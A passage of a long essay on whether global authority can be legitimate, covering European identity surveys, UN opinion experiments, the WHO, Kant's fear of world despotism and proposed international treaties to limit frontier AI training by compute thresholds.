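Feelings of belonging have grown more clearly. *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (European Commission, 2026), based on 26,415 interviews in March and April 2026, reports that 75 per cent of people in the EU feel that they are EU citizens, ranging from 92 per cent in Luxembourg to 56 per cent in Greece. The share was the same in spring 2025, when the European Commission (2025) called it the highest in more than two decades. Debomy (2025) estimates that Brexit automatically raised the EU's averages by about two points, but finds that this does not explain away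 the favourable trend of recent years.

People who "definitely" feel like European citizens are a minority almost everywhere, according to Pagnoncelli's *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection* (2026), which makes it easy to conclude that legitimate global authority needs a global people. Most studies of European identity, however, rely on a single question, which asks whether people see themselves as partly European or only as members of their nation. EUDENTIFY, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, built a broader measure for this reason. Theresa Kuhn, a professor of European studies, concludes that European identity has grown over the past 15 years despite the euro crisis and Brexit. In *Report indicates EU citizens feel increasingly European* (2024), she partly credits the euro and open borders, which have made the EU tangible. Habermas predicted this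 kind of effect, though it came more from money and travel than from constitutional debate.

The shared public debate Grimm had in mind has been slower to appear. In the same 2026 European Commission survey, only 17 per cent of people said they often discuss European politics with friends and relatives, and 30 per cent said they never do. For national politics, the figures were 26 and 19 per cent. In France, 49 per cent said they never discuss European politics. It is hard to tell whether the news media carry a shared debate, because studies that claim to find one often use measures that parallel national debates would also satisfy (Conrad 2006). During the Greek debt crisis, for instance, German and Greek newspapers covered the same story every day, but many German papers wrote about taxpayers' money while many Greek papers wrote about pension cuts.

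The hardest test of a people is whether those who lose a vote comply even when they must give something up. In September 2015 EU ministers decided by majority vote to spread 120,000 asylum seekers across the member states. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against. Hungary took in nobody under the scheme, and in a referendum the next year 98 per cent of the valid votes went against such quotas, although too few people voted for the result to count. In 2020, by contrast, the members agreed to borrow up to 750 billion euros together to recover from the pandemic, and to give out more than half of it as grants, mostly to poorer and harder-hit countries. That was a large act of solidarity, but it required unanimous agreement among governments, so none of them had to comply with a vote it had lost.

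Kantner (2006) takes a middle position, arguing that EU citizens need a strong common identity only in extraordinary situations and ethically sensitive fields, not for everyday democratic government. This fits the EU's record fairly well. Europeans live with thousands of common rules on food labels and bank deposits, but they have not managed to share out refugees by majority vote.

Grimm was therefore too pessimistic about whether a sense of belonging could grow without a common language, but largely right about debate. Habermas was right that institutions can change how people see themselves, though this has happened slowly and people do not yet accept defeat on sensitive questions. Habermas did not expect the process to extend to the whole world. According to Eriksen's *Towards a World Domestic Policy*, he held that the values people share globally are too thin to support anything as closely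 integrated as a state.

### What people say they want from global bodies

Surveys suggest that most people do not reject global authority, though one might expect them to if there is no global people. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022), Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked which rules people would prefer for the UN. They surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, as Democracy Without Borders reports.

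The researchers used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. Each person chose between versions of the UN with different features. One version might have binding decisions, no vetoes and its own taxes, while another kept the vetoes and relied on government contributions. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* lists the other features, which included how countries' delegates get their posts, how many votes each country has and how the UN enforces its decisions. By comparing many choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a version's appeal.

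Ghassim and colleagues found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. But people's preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. They judged a global institution at least partly as Indians or Americans, as someone who doubts that a global people exists would expect.

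In 2024 Ghassim and Markus Pauli published a larger experiment, in which they asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries directly about a world government. Ghassim's *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports, as the main finding, majority support for a world government that is democratic and deals only with global issues. A government that met those two conditions would resemble Tännsjö's early proposal or Cabrera's federation much more than a centralised state.

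The economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would pay for permits, and every adult on earth would get an equal share of the money. Most respondents supported the plan. In follow-up surveys, the economists told Europeans and Americans that the typical person in their country would lose money. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported it.

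### From an answer to obedience

These surveys measure perceived legitimacy, mostly of hypothetical bodies. A conjoint experiment is particularly limited here, because someone who prefers one version of the UN to another might not want to obey either.

Europe has shown how far support for a political idea can exceed support for a specific version of it. In autumn 2004 about two thirds of people in the EU told pollsters that they favoured a European constitution, and support was at least as high in France and the Netherlands. Within a year, French and Dutch voters rejected the actual text. By then the idea had become a document with hundreds of articles, and voters could also use the referendums to punish their own governments. Support may be similarly fragile among the 81 per cent of Europeans who, in the 2026 figures that Pagnoncelli reports, want a common security and defence policy. Pollsters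 did not ask them whether they would let other countries outvote their own on sending its soldiers to war.

Fabre and his colleagues tested whether people's stated support for the carbon scheme was sincere. They asked some people to sign a petition for the scheme, telling them it would go to the head of government, and support held up. They also ran a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list they support, so nobody has to reveal a view on any one of them, and found no sign that people had been pretending. The support seems to be sincere, but signing a petition is much easier than paying a higher fuel bill because foreigners voted for it.

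Support for an international body could also weaken when politicians attack it. In 2021 Ghassim tested this on more than 32,000 people in ten countries, using criticism of the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Criticism by governments and protesters had some limited effect, depending on the organisation. Statements and reforms by the organisations did not raise support on their own, but they generally cancelled out the effect of the criticism. This suggests that support does not collapse at the first hostile message, but an experiment cannot reproduce years of attacks by a national leader.

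Ordinary people also rarely get the chance to obey or disobey a global body, because its orders usually go to governments. Public opinion matters mainly by making it politically easier or harder for a government to comply. So the surveys are good evidence against the claim that people everywhere would reject any authority above their state, but they provide little evidence about whether a government could keep its voters' support while carrying out a decision that hurt them.

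### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Some philosophers think global authority can be legitimate without a global people. In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that people need the idea of legitimacy to decide which international bodies to support, even when they disagree about justice and would each have designed the body differently. If legitimacy required full global democracy, no existing body would deserve support, and people would lose the benefits of cooperation while they waited. The consent of states alone is too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice.

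Their own standard has six parts:

- **Consent of democratic states.** Governments that answer to their own people must continue to accept the body.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the most basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must achieve something that people could not get without it, and its legitimacy comes into question if a clearly better alternative is within reach.
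- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart badly and persistently from its own procedures and goals.
- **Reliable information.** Outsiders must be able to find out, at reasonable cost, whether it meets the other conditions.
- **Openness to challenge.** Critics must be able to dispute its goals and the terms on which it answers for its actions, and it must be able to change in response.

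Buchanan and Keohane did not treat all these conditions as strictly necessary. A body that meets more of them, and meets them more fully, has a stronger claim to legitimacy. The last two are meant to serve some of the purposes that elections serve within a country, with journalists, campaign groups and scientists taking the place of voters.

The main objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A committee of honest experts could pass even if nobody had voted for it or could vote it out. People in undemocratic countries count for little in the consent test, although the rules bind them too. The test of comparative benefit also depends on which alternatives are available, so a powerful state can keep a flawed body looking legitimate by blocking every better one. Buchanan and Keohane could answer that legitimacy is meant to require less than justice, and that a body open to challenge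 can improve. That answer is fair when states can refuse to obey the body, but weaker when the body can force them to comply.

### How the World Health Organization measures up

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows the value and limits of the standard. Most democracies belong to it, but the United States left in January 2026, so the WHO has weaker democratic consent than before. It does not persist in violating basic rights, but an independent commission reported in 2021 that staff and contractors had sexually abused women during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the 83 alleged abusers the commission identified, 21 had worked for the WHO.

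The World Health Organization's benefits are much easier to show. It led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Twice a year it recommends which strains flu vaccines should cover, using samples from laboratories in more than 120 countries, and no other organisation could easily take over that network. Its integrity is more doubtful. In 2014 it waited until August to declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa, about four and a half months after laboratories had confirmed the outbreak, and a panel it had appointed criticised the delay.

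The World Health Organization does worst on information, largely because it depends on what governments tell it. In 2025 its expert group on the origins of Covid-19 said that China had still not shared much of the data the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients. But the organisation does answer to critics, though slowly. The group made its complaint public, and outside reviews of the pandemic led members to amend the organisation's rules in 2024.

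On balance the WHO meets Buchanan and Keohane's standard, so it has a good claim to have its warnings taken seriously and its reporting rules obeyed. Hardly anyone would infer that it may order a lockdown in Brazil, and the pandemic agreement its members adopted in 2025 expressly denies it that power. The standard seems right for a body that gathers information, coordinates and recommends. A body that could close schools or take a large share of people's taxes would need something more, and the most obvious candidate is voters who could remove its leaders. This brings back Grimm's question of who those voters are.

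### What would settle the dispute

Part of this disagreement is moral, and surveys can't settle that part. Even if everyone willingly obeyed a panel of experts that no voter could remove, Grimm could still deny that the panel had a right to rule.

The factual part of the question is whether people come to accept serious defeats because they have lived under common institutions, or only where they already trusted one another. Following one country as its institutions change is a better test than comparing members of an institution with non-members, because countries with more trust are more likely to join. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, and by that spring support for the currency there had risen 13 points to 55 per cent, according to the European Commission. Yet only 57 per cent of Bulgarians feel that they are EU citizens, one of the lowest shares in the union. Evidence from one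 country over a few months proves very little, but if the share who feel they are EU citizens also rose over the next decade, and did so faster than in similar countries outside the euro, that would support Habermas.

The most useful evidence would come from majority decisions that ordinary voters noticed and disliked. Researchers could interview the same people before and after their country was outvoted and see whether they punished a government that complied. Grimm's view predicts that they would, unless a common public debate had come first. Habermas's view predicts that they would do so less often the longer they had shared a parliament with the winners. If people obeyed bodies that met Buchanan and Keohane's standard regardless of how much they identified with one another, a common people would matter less than Grimm or Habermas thought.

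There is little to study at the world level because no global body yet makes majority decisions that noticeably affect people's wages or taxes. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions by a vote of its fifteen members, but most people in the countries that must apply them never notice the cost.

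## Would a world state become a despotism?

A government is difficult to keep in check when hardly anyone pays attention to its decisions. Kant expected a similar problem to ruin a world state, and many philosophers who oppose one today cite him.

In 1793 Kant warned that uniting the world under a single ruler might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. Two years later, in *On Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that laws lose force as a government extends its reach. A single power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. It could keep the peace only by draining everyone's energy, and he called the result the "graveyard of freedom". He thought a better peace would come from lively competition between peoples.

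Rawls said he was following Kant when he predicted that a world government would be either a global despotism or a "fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife". A reviewer in the libertarian Mises Review considers this the best passage in his book. Rawls added little argument of his own, and Koenig-Archibugi lists him among the theorists who dismissed a world state simply by referring to what Kant had written two centuries earlier.

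The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr saw a link between Rawls's two outcomes, a government that is too strong and one that is too weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a world government without enough social cohesion among its people would need authoritarian methods to rule at all. Yugoslavia went through both outcomes in turn. Tito's one-party state held its peoples together for decades, and about ten years after his death the country broke up in civil war.

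### How distance could produce a despot

Kant never explained in one place why a world state would be more despotic than an ordinary one. In *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*, the philosopher Bo Fang tries to reconstruct the explanation from across Kant's writings.

A ruler is a despot in Kant's sense if he treats the public's power as his private will. Fang distinguishes two ways this can happen. In the cruder way, the same people make the laws and carry them out, so they can change any rule that gets in their way. An assembly can do this as easily as a king. In 406 BC the Athenian assembly condemned eight generals to death in a single vote, although custom entitled each of them to a separate trial. In the subtler way, one body makes the laws and another applies them, but the laws serve some private interest and not everyone could reasonably have agreed to them.

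Kant thought that any supreme power might go wrong in these ways, because whoever supervises the rulers is human too. He put his hope in public debate. A ruler has to expect resistance to an unjust law only if people have shown before that they notice such laws and will object. They object partly for honour and partly because they understand that the law affects their own interests. This is why Kant called freedom of speech the only safeguard of the people's rights.

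Fang argues that distance would weaken people's motives for taking part in politics. They would live far from the officials who ruled them, and a world government's laws would often be too general for anyone to see their effect. A Peruvian farmer who loses her water to a mine knows whom to blame and can get her neighbours to protest. She is much less likely to have followed the change in a global code on water rights that made the mine lawful. A few intellectuals might follow such changes, but a ruler can ignore intellectuals if nobody else is listening. Fang doubts that better technology would help, because governments have more money and more reason to use technology, such as AI surveillance, than citizens do.

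Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, thought people learned to care about public affairs by managing small ones in their own towns. Fang replies that local governments in a Kantian state have only the powers that the central government gives them, so people who can remove their mayor still cannot stop an injustice that the central government imposes.

Fang's last argument is that a world state would have no foreign rivals to restrain its ruler. Kant wrote in 1786 that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism. A state needs wealth to be strong, and people do not start businesses without some freedom. They also use that freedom to educate themselves and press for reform. A world ruler could let trade and learning decline without fearing a stronger neighbour. Fang concludes that Kant would have opposed even a republican world state that everyone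 had joined voluntarily.

### Conquest or size

Kleingeld denies that Kant thought a union of states was more likely to be despotic than its members. She notes that he made his remark about soulless despotism while discussing "universal monarchy", by which she thinks he meant an empire that forms when one strong state absorbs the rest. He did not make this complaint about a federation. She argues that if he had objected to every transfer of sovereignty, he would have criticised the founding of the United States, and he did not. According to Fang, Arthur Ripstein similarly reads the remark as a rejection of colonialism. If they are right, Rawls could not cite Kant as an authority against a world federation.

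Fang answers that Kant knew most states had begun in violence, so how a state began cannot determine how it will govern. England's kings took the country by conquest in 1066, but their successors eventually had to share power with a parliament. Fang also points out that in 1793 Kant worried about what universal peace might lead to, a danger that arises after the world state exists.

The 1795 passage partly supports both sides. Kant describes one power outgrowing the others, which is Kleingeld's empire. But his reason, that laws lose force as government expands, would apply as much to a union that everyone had been glad to join as to one formed by conquest. He probably feared a single centre that governed everybody directly, however it had come about. A federation whose centre has only a few powers would avoid much, though not necessarily all, of that danger.

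Conquest is an unlikely route to a world state. In *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, an article for Democracy Without Borders, Koenig-Archibugi rules it out because the world has nine nuclear powers and 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries. If states ever unite, they will probably do so by agreement. Kant would have no objection to such a union on Kleingeld's reading, but he still would on Fang's. Reading Kant cannot settle whether that objection is right, because the question is largely factual.

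Critics of a world state use the word "tyranny" for at least four different predictions. They expect law and public debate to weaken as a state grows. They think a ruler without rivals would have no reason to leave people free. They also point out that nobody could leave a world state, and that no outsider could free the people in it. Someone could accept one of these predictions and reject another.

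### Are larger states less democratic?

Size alone does not turn law into anarchy. Distance did weaken law when messages travelled slowly. Orders from Madrid took months to reach Mexico or Peru, and Spanish officials there set aside the ones they disliked with the formula "I obey but do not comply." Today an order arrives in seconds. About 640 million Indians voted in the general election of 2024, while Somalia, with roughly one seventieth of India's population, has struggled for decades to enforce any national law.

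The effect of size on democracy is less clear. According to the political scientist Carsten Anckar, Plato, Aristotle, Rousseau and Montesquieu all thought democracy suited small states, mainly because they expected the people there to be alike. Modern data give them some support. Veenendaal, in *Politics and Democracy in Microstates*, cites several studies in which countries with fewer people tend to score higher on measures of democracy, such as those of the American organisation Freedom House. He adds that nobody has explained this satisfactorily. Many of the smallest democracies are islands and former British colonies, so something other than size may explain the pattern. Brunei, with fewer than half a million people, is an absolute monarchy. Veenendaal also did fieldwork in four microstates, including San Marino and the Seychelles, and found politics there more personal and less democratic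 than their institutions suggested.

A larger population seems to weaken some parts of democracy and strengthen others. *Population and Politics* (2020), by Veenendaal and the American political scientist John Gerring, finds that people in larger communities take less part in politics and feel less able to influence it, other things being equal. Nearly every study they reviewed found the same. This fits Fang's argument, as does the European evidence that people discuss the EU's politics less than their own country's. But elections tend to be closer in larger districts, partly because more people are available to challenge the incumbent. A ruling party that might lose the next election has a reason not to abuse its power, even if many people don't vote.

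People also sometimes pay more attention to a distant government than to a near one. Only about 23 per cent of New York City's registered voters voted in the 2021 mayoral election, while about two thirds of eligible Americans had voted for president the year before. Most voters presumably thought more was at stake in the presidential election, and a world government that could raise taxes or send troops might get people's attention for the same reason.

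The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought that an ordinary citizen's chance to take part effectively in a world government's decisions would "diminish to the vanishing point" (quoted in Koenig-Archibugi, *Is global democracy possible?*, 2011). A world parliament with 800 seats would have one member for about every ten million people. India's lower house has one for about every 2.7 million, and Iceland's parliament has one for about every 6,000. By this measure, going from Iceland to India dilutes a vote by a factor of more than 400, while going from India to the whole world dilutes it by a factor of less than four. If democracy can survive the first step, it is hard to see why it could not survive the second.

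Koenig-Archibugi argues in the same article that countries have become democratic without being small, rich, equal or culturally uniform. The only condition he finds that all of them met is some degree of political centralisation. This shows that a global democracy is possible, but gives little indication of how long it would last.

### A forecast for a state that has never existed

For his later book, Koenig-Archibugi tried to estimate how long a democratic world state would stay democratic. He used a machine-learning program to find the combinations of features that best predicted whether a democracy would survive, in several decades of data on nearly two hundred countries. The features included ethnic, religious and linguistic diversity, income and inequality. He then applied the resulting models to the whole world, treating it as one very diverse and unequal country that had started out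 as a democracy. He reports for Democracy Without Borders that its estimated chance of staying democratic in the long run was rather high, and similar to the average for countries that have been democratic at some time since 1900.

This is the best evidence so far against the view that a world state would inevitably become a tyranny. Opponents who say the world is too diverse or too unequal for democracy now have to explain why diversity and inequality have not had that effect within countries.

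One serious limit of the forecast, however, is that every country in the data had neighbours to which people could flee, rivals that could threaten it and foreign governments that could put pressure on it. No statistical model could estimate from these data what happens without them. The forecast therefore bears on diversity, inequality and perhaps size, but it cannot test the predictions about rivals, exit and rescue.

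The other limit is that an average democracy is not especially safe. Germany's failed in 1933 and Chile's in 1973. If a democratic world state had a one per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. That risk might be acceptable in one country among two hundred, because the others carry on and can help it recover, but a world state would have no others to do so.

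### Rulers without rivals

Foreign competition has sometimes forced rulers to free people. Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies in 1856, and the defeat helped persuade the tsar to abolish serfdom five years later. But rivalry can also give rulers a reason to take freedom away. In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American government began sending about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps. North Korea's rulers have justified decades of extreme repression by pointing to foreign enemies.

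Kant argued both ways about competition between states. Kleingeld emphasises Kant's view that the threat of war restricts citizens' freedom and uses up money that a state could have spent on educating them. Kant presumably thought that competition did more good than harm early in history, but that this later reversed. That view is possible, but it gives Fang less support, because a world state would exist in the later stage.

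Rivals may also force a ruler to grant only economic freedom. China's leaders began to free its economy in the late 1970s, partly because the country had fallen so far behind its neighbours. It became a great power without letting voters remove the Communist Party. Even without rivals, a world ruler would want tax revenue and could not blame shortages on a foreign enemy. There is no good evidence that rulers would be worse on balance without rivals, so this prediction should carry little weight.

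### No exit and no rescue

People can escape a bad government by leaving, and rulers who fear losing them may treat them better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* strongly supports free migration and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, but it opposes a world state, mainly because escaping one would be almost impossible. More than 150,000 French Protestants fled abroad when Louis XIV outlawed their worship in 1685, and the ruler of Brandenburg attracted many of them with land and tax relief, but a single world state would have left them no other country to go to.

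Defenders of a world state can answer that most people already have little chance to leave their country. Fewer than four per cent of the world's people live outside the country where they were born, and many others would move if another country let them in. Emery Reves, a publicist who campaigned for world government in the 1940s, called the nation-state "the modern Bastille" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A world federation could give everyone the right to move between its members. About six million Black Americans used such a right when they left the segregated South between the 1910s and 1970.

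Moving within a federation does not help people who are persecuted by the federal government or with its support. Anthony Burns fled slavery only as far as Boston, where he was still subject to federal law, while tens of thousands of others escaped that law by going on to Canada. A world federation might make it much easier to get away from a local tyrant, but there would be no country outside it to flee to.

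People escape despots by fleeing more often than through rescue by outsiders. One such rescue came in 1979, when the Tanzanian army and Ugandan exiles overthrew Idi Amin, whose government had killed at least tens of thousands of Ugandans. But armies also cross borders to crush freedom. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and four allies invaded Czechoslovakia because its government had lifted censorship and promised other reforms, and nobody came to help. Defenders of a world republic have such invasions in mind when they say that a world of separate states allows domination, meaning that a strong state can interfere with a weak one as it pleases and no law stops it.

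Nobody can invade Russia, China or North Korea to free their people either, since all three have nuclear weapons. Their citizens would therefore lose little if a world state made rescue by force impossible everywhere, but they would still lose the other help foreign countries give. The African National Congress ran its campaign against apartheid largely from Zambia, because the South African government had banned it. Dissidents need somewhere their government does not control, and a despotic world government would control everywhere unless parts of the world could defy it.

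### What a federal design can prevent

A federation might preserve such places. Fang dismisses local self-rule because Kant thought all local power came from the centre, but in a genuine federation the constitution gives the members powers that the centre cannot simply take back. An opposition party that loses the world election could still govern Brazil or Kenya and run its schools, courts and police. Its officials would have the money and standing to challenge the centre, and people would have a reason to listen to them. This considerably weakens Fang's argument from distance.

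However, national governments have taken powers back from regions and states. Russia is a federation on paper, but in 2004 Vladimir Putin replaced the election of regional governors with a system in which the president chose them. In July 1932 Germany's national government removed the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest state. The Prussian ministers had tens of thousands of police but decided not to use them against the army. In 1934 the Nazis abolished all the state parliaments.

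So the members of a world federation would need more than a written list of powers. They would have to keep most of the tax revenue and the police, and perhaps some troops, and enough of them would have to be willing to act together when the centre overreached. But members able to defeat the centre might also go to war with one another. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni, whom Koenig-Archibugi discusses, thinks global institutions should at once bring informal power under rules, avoid concentrating power and keep citizens active and watchful. A centre strong enough to stop another invasion of Czechoslovakia would do well at bringing power under rules, but it might concentrate too much power in itself.

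Federal design can therefore make despotism less likely, but it does much less to protect people once the central government has broken the member states' resistance. Those people could not leave, and nobody outside could help them. Kant and Rawls were wrong to treat despotism or civil war as the certain result of a world government, or at least had no evidence for such confidence. The better objection is that a world government's failure might last far longer than an ordinary state's. How much this should count depends on how dangerous the present system is. Someone who thinks separate states will probably fight a nuclear war might reasonably accept the risk.

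### Bodies short of a world state

Some of these dangers can arise without a world state. Fang's argument from distance applies even more strongly to bodies like the Basel Committee, whose rules on bank capital affect almost everyone, though few people take an interest in them. Voters cannot remove the committee's members, and most could not name them. An agency with sole control of one activity would also have no rival to be compared with. For example, nobody could have checked the safety record of Baruch's atomic authority against a competitor's.

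Exit and rescue remain possible as long as states keep their own territory and forces. The United States left the World Health Organization, and a government that depends too heavily on a global body to leave it can still shelter people whom other members want to punish. But even a weak global body can make it harder for a wanted person to escape. Interpol, the international police organisation, cannot arrest anyone, but it circulates requests to find and detain wanted people among its nearly two hundred member countries. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and become a refugee in Australia, after Bahrain requested his arrest through Interpol. Interpol cancelled the notice within days because its rules protect refugees from the countries they have fled. Thailand still held him for more than two months, and released him only after a campaign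 by footballers and the Australian government.

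## What kind of association the proposed AI treaties would create

In 1946, Baruch proposed giving an international agency the final say over atomic energy. No government has ever given an international agency that power over a dangerous technology, but several groups now want something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. They fear that criminals will use these systems to make biological weapons, or that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially all mental work) before anyone knows how to control it.

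Supporters of an AI treaty want one mainly because no country can stop the race to superintelligence alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Each government therefore has a reason to carry on, even if it would prefer everyone to stop.

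### AI diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit what developers may train. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi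 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured guardrails for AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026), while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

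The most specific commitment concerns armies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi both want a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

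Wider talks have also produced no binding limits. At a UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva that ended on 21 November, scores of countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. That week, more than twenty countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding government oversight of frontier AI.

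The United Nations already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a panel of forty scientific experts, who assess evidence but may not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

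China has gone further towards founding an organisation. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed a treaty to establish it in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than one in six members of the United Nations.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could later admit some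 of them as members.

The main limit is on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The treaty would have two thresholds:

- Developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
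- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly four and five times the threshold amount of compute, respectively. Scher and colleagues prefer a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount.

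The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a hidden group of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and about two years to reach the upper one, above which training is forbidden.

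Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, partly by looking for data centres' heavy use of electricity. Governments would track new chips from the factory, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. The treaty would also restrict some research, because a developer with better training methods could build a more capable model without exceeding the compute limit. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research.

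Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries". They expect nearly every government to follow once the United States and China agree. Their proposal offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. If these measures failed, the coalition would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence.

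This goes beyond an ordinary treaty, which creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Members may refuse to sell chips to a country outside the treaty, but they would need a justification other than the treaty, such as self-defence, for disabling its data centres.

### Permission to build

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, which would let developers train very large models if they met safety conditions. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and how the developer protects against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, could pause development if its members judged the risks unacceptable.

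The network's power would rest on tests that are not yet very reliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The British institute acknowledged in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof. The AI policy researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He recommends tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. A company could carry on under Righetti's approach until the institutes had shown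 that its model was dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil's approach would require it to stop until it had shown that the model was safe, which could amount to a ban with today's tests.

A network also needs a way to settle disagreements. Suppose the American institute finds a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute does not. If a majority of institutes can pause the model anyway, the network is supranational, meaning it can bind a state without that state's consent to each decision. If each institute decides only for its own country, the treaty only coordinates national regulation.

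### Principles first and limits later

With a framework convention, governments first agree on principles, regular meetings and a secretariat. They add binding limits later in protocols, which each country can choose whether to join. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. The climate convention of 1992 had less success. Its Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it.

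Balakrishnan did not say which limits an AI convention should eventually contain. A more detailed 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would ban anything above an "unacceptable" level until better safeguards exist. This laboratory is the closest equivalent in these plans to Baruch's Authority, which was to run dangerous activities itself.

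The slow pace of protocols is a particular problem for AI, because a limit on compute becomes outdated as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to revise the limit, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Parliaments could not ratify a new protocol for each revision.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten the schedule for phasing out chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members. Members have so far made these decisions by consensus, but each government knows that the others could outvote it. A similar rule for AI would turn the convention from a series of meetings into a political association, because governments would have accepted in advance a procedure that could produce decisions they oppose.

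### A coalition of democracies

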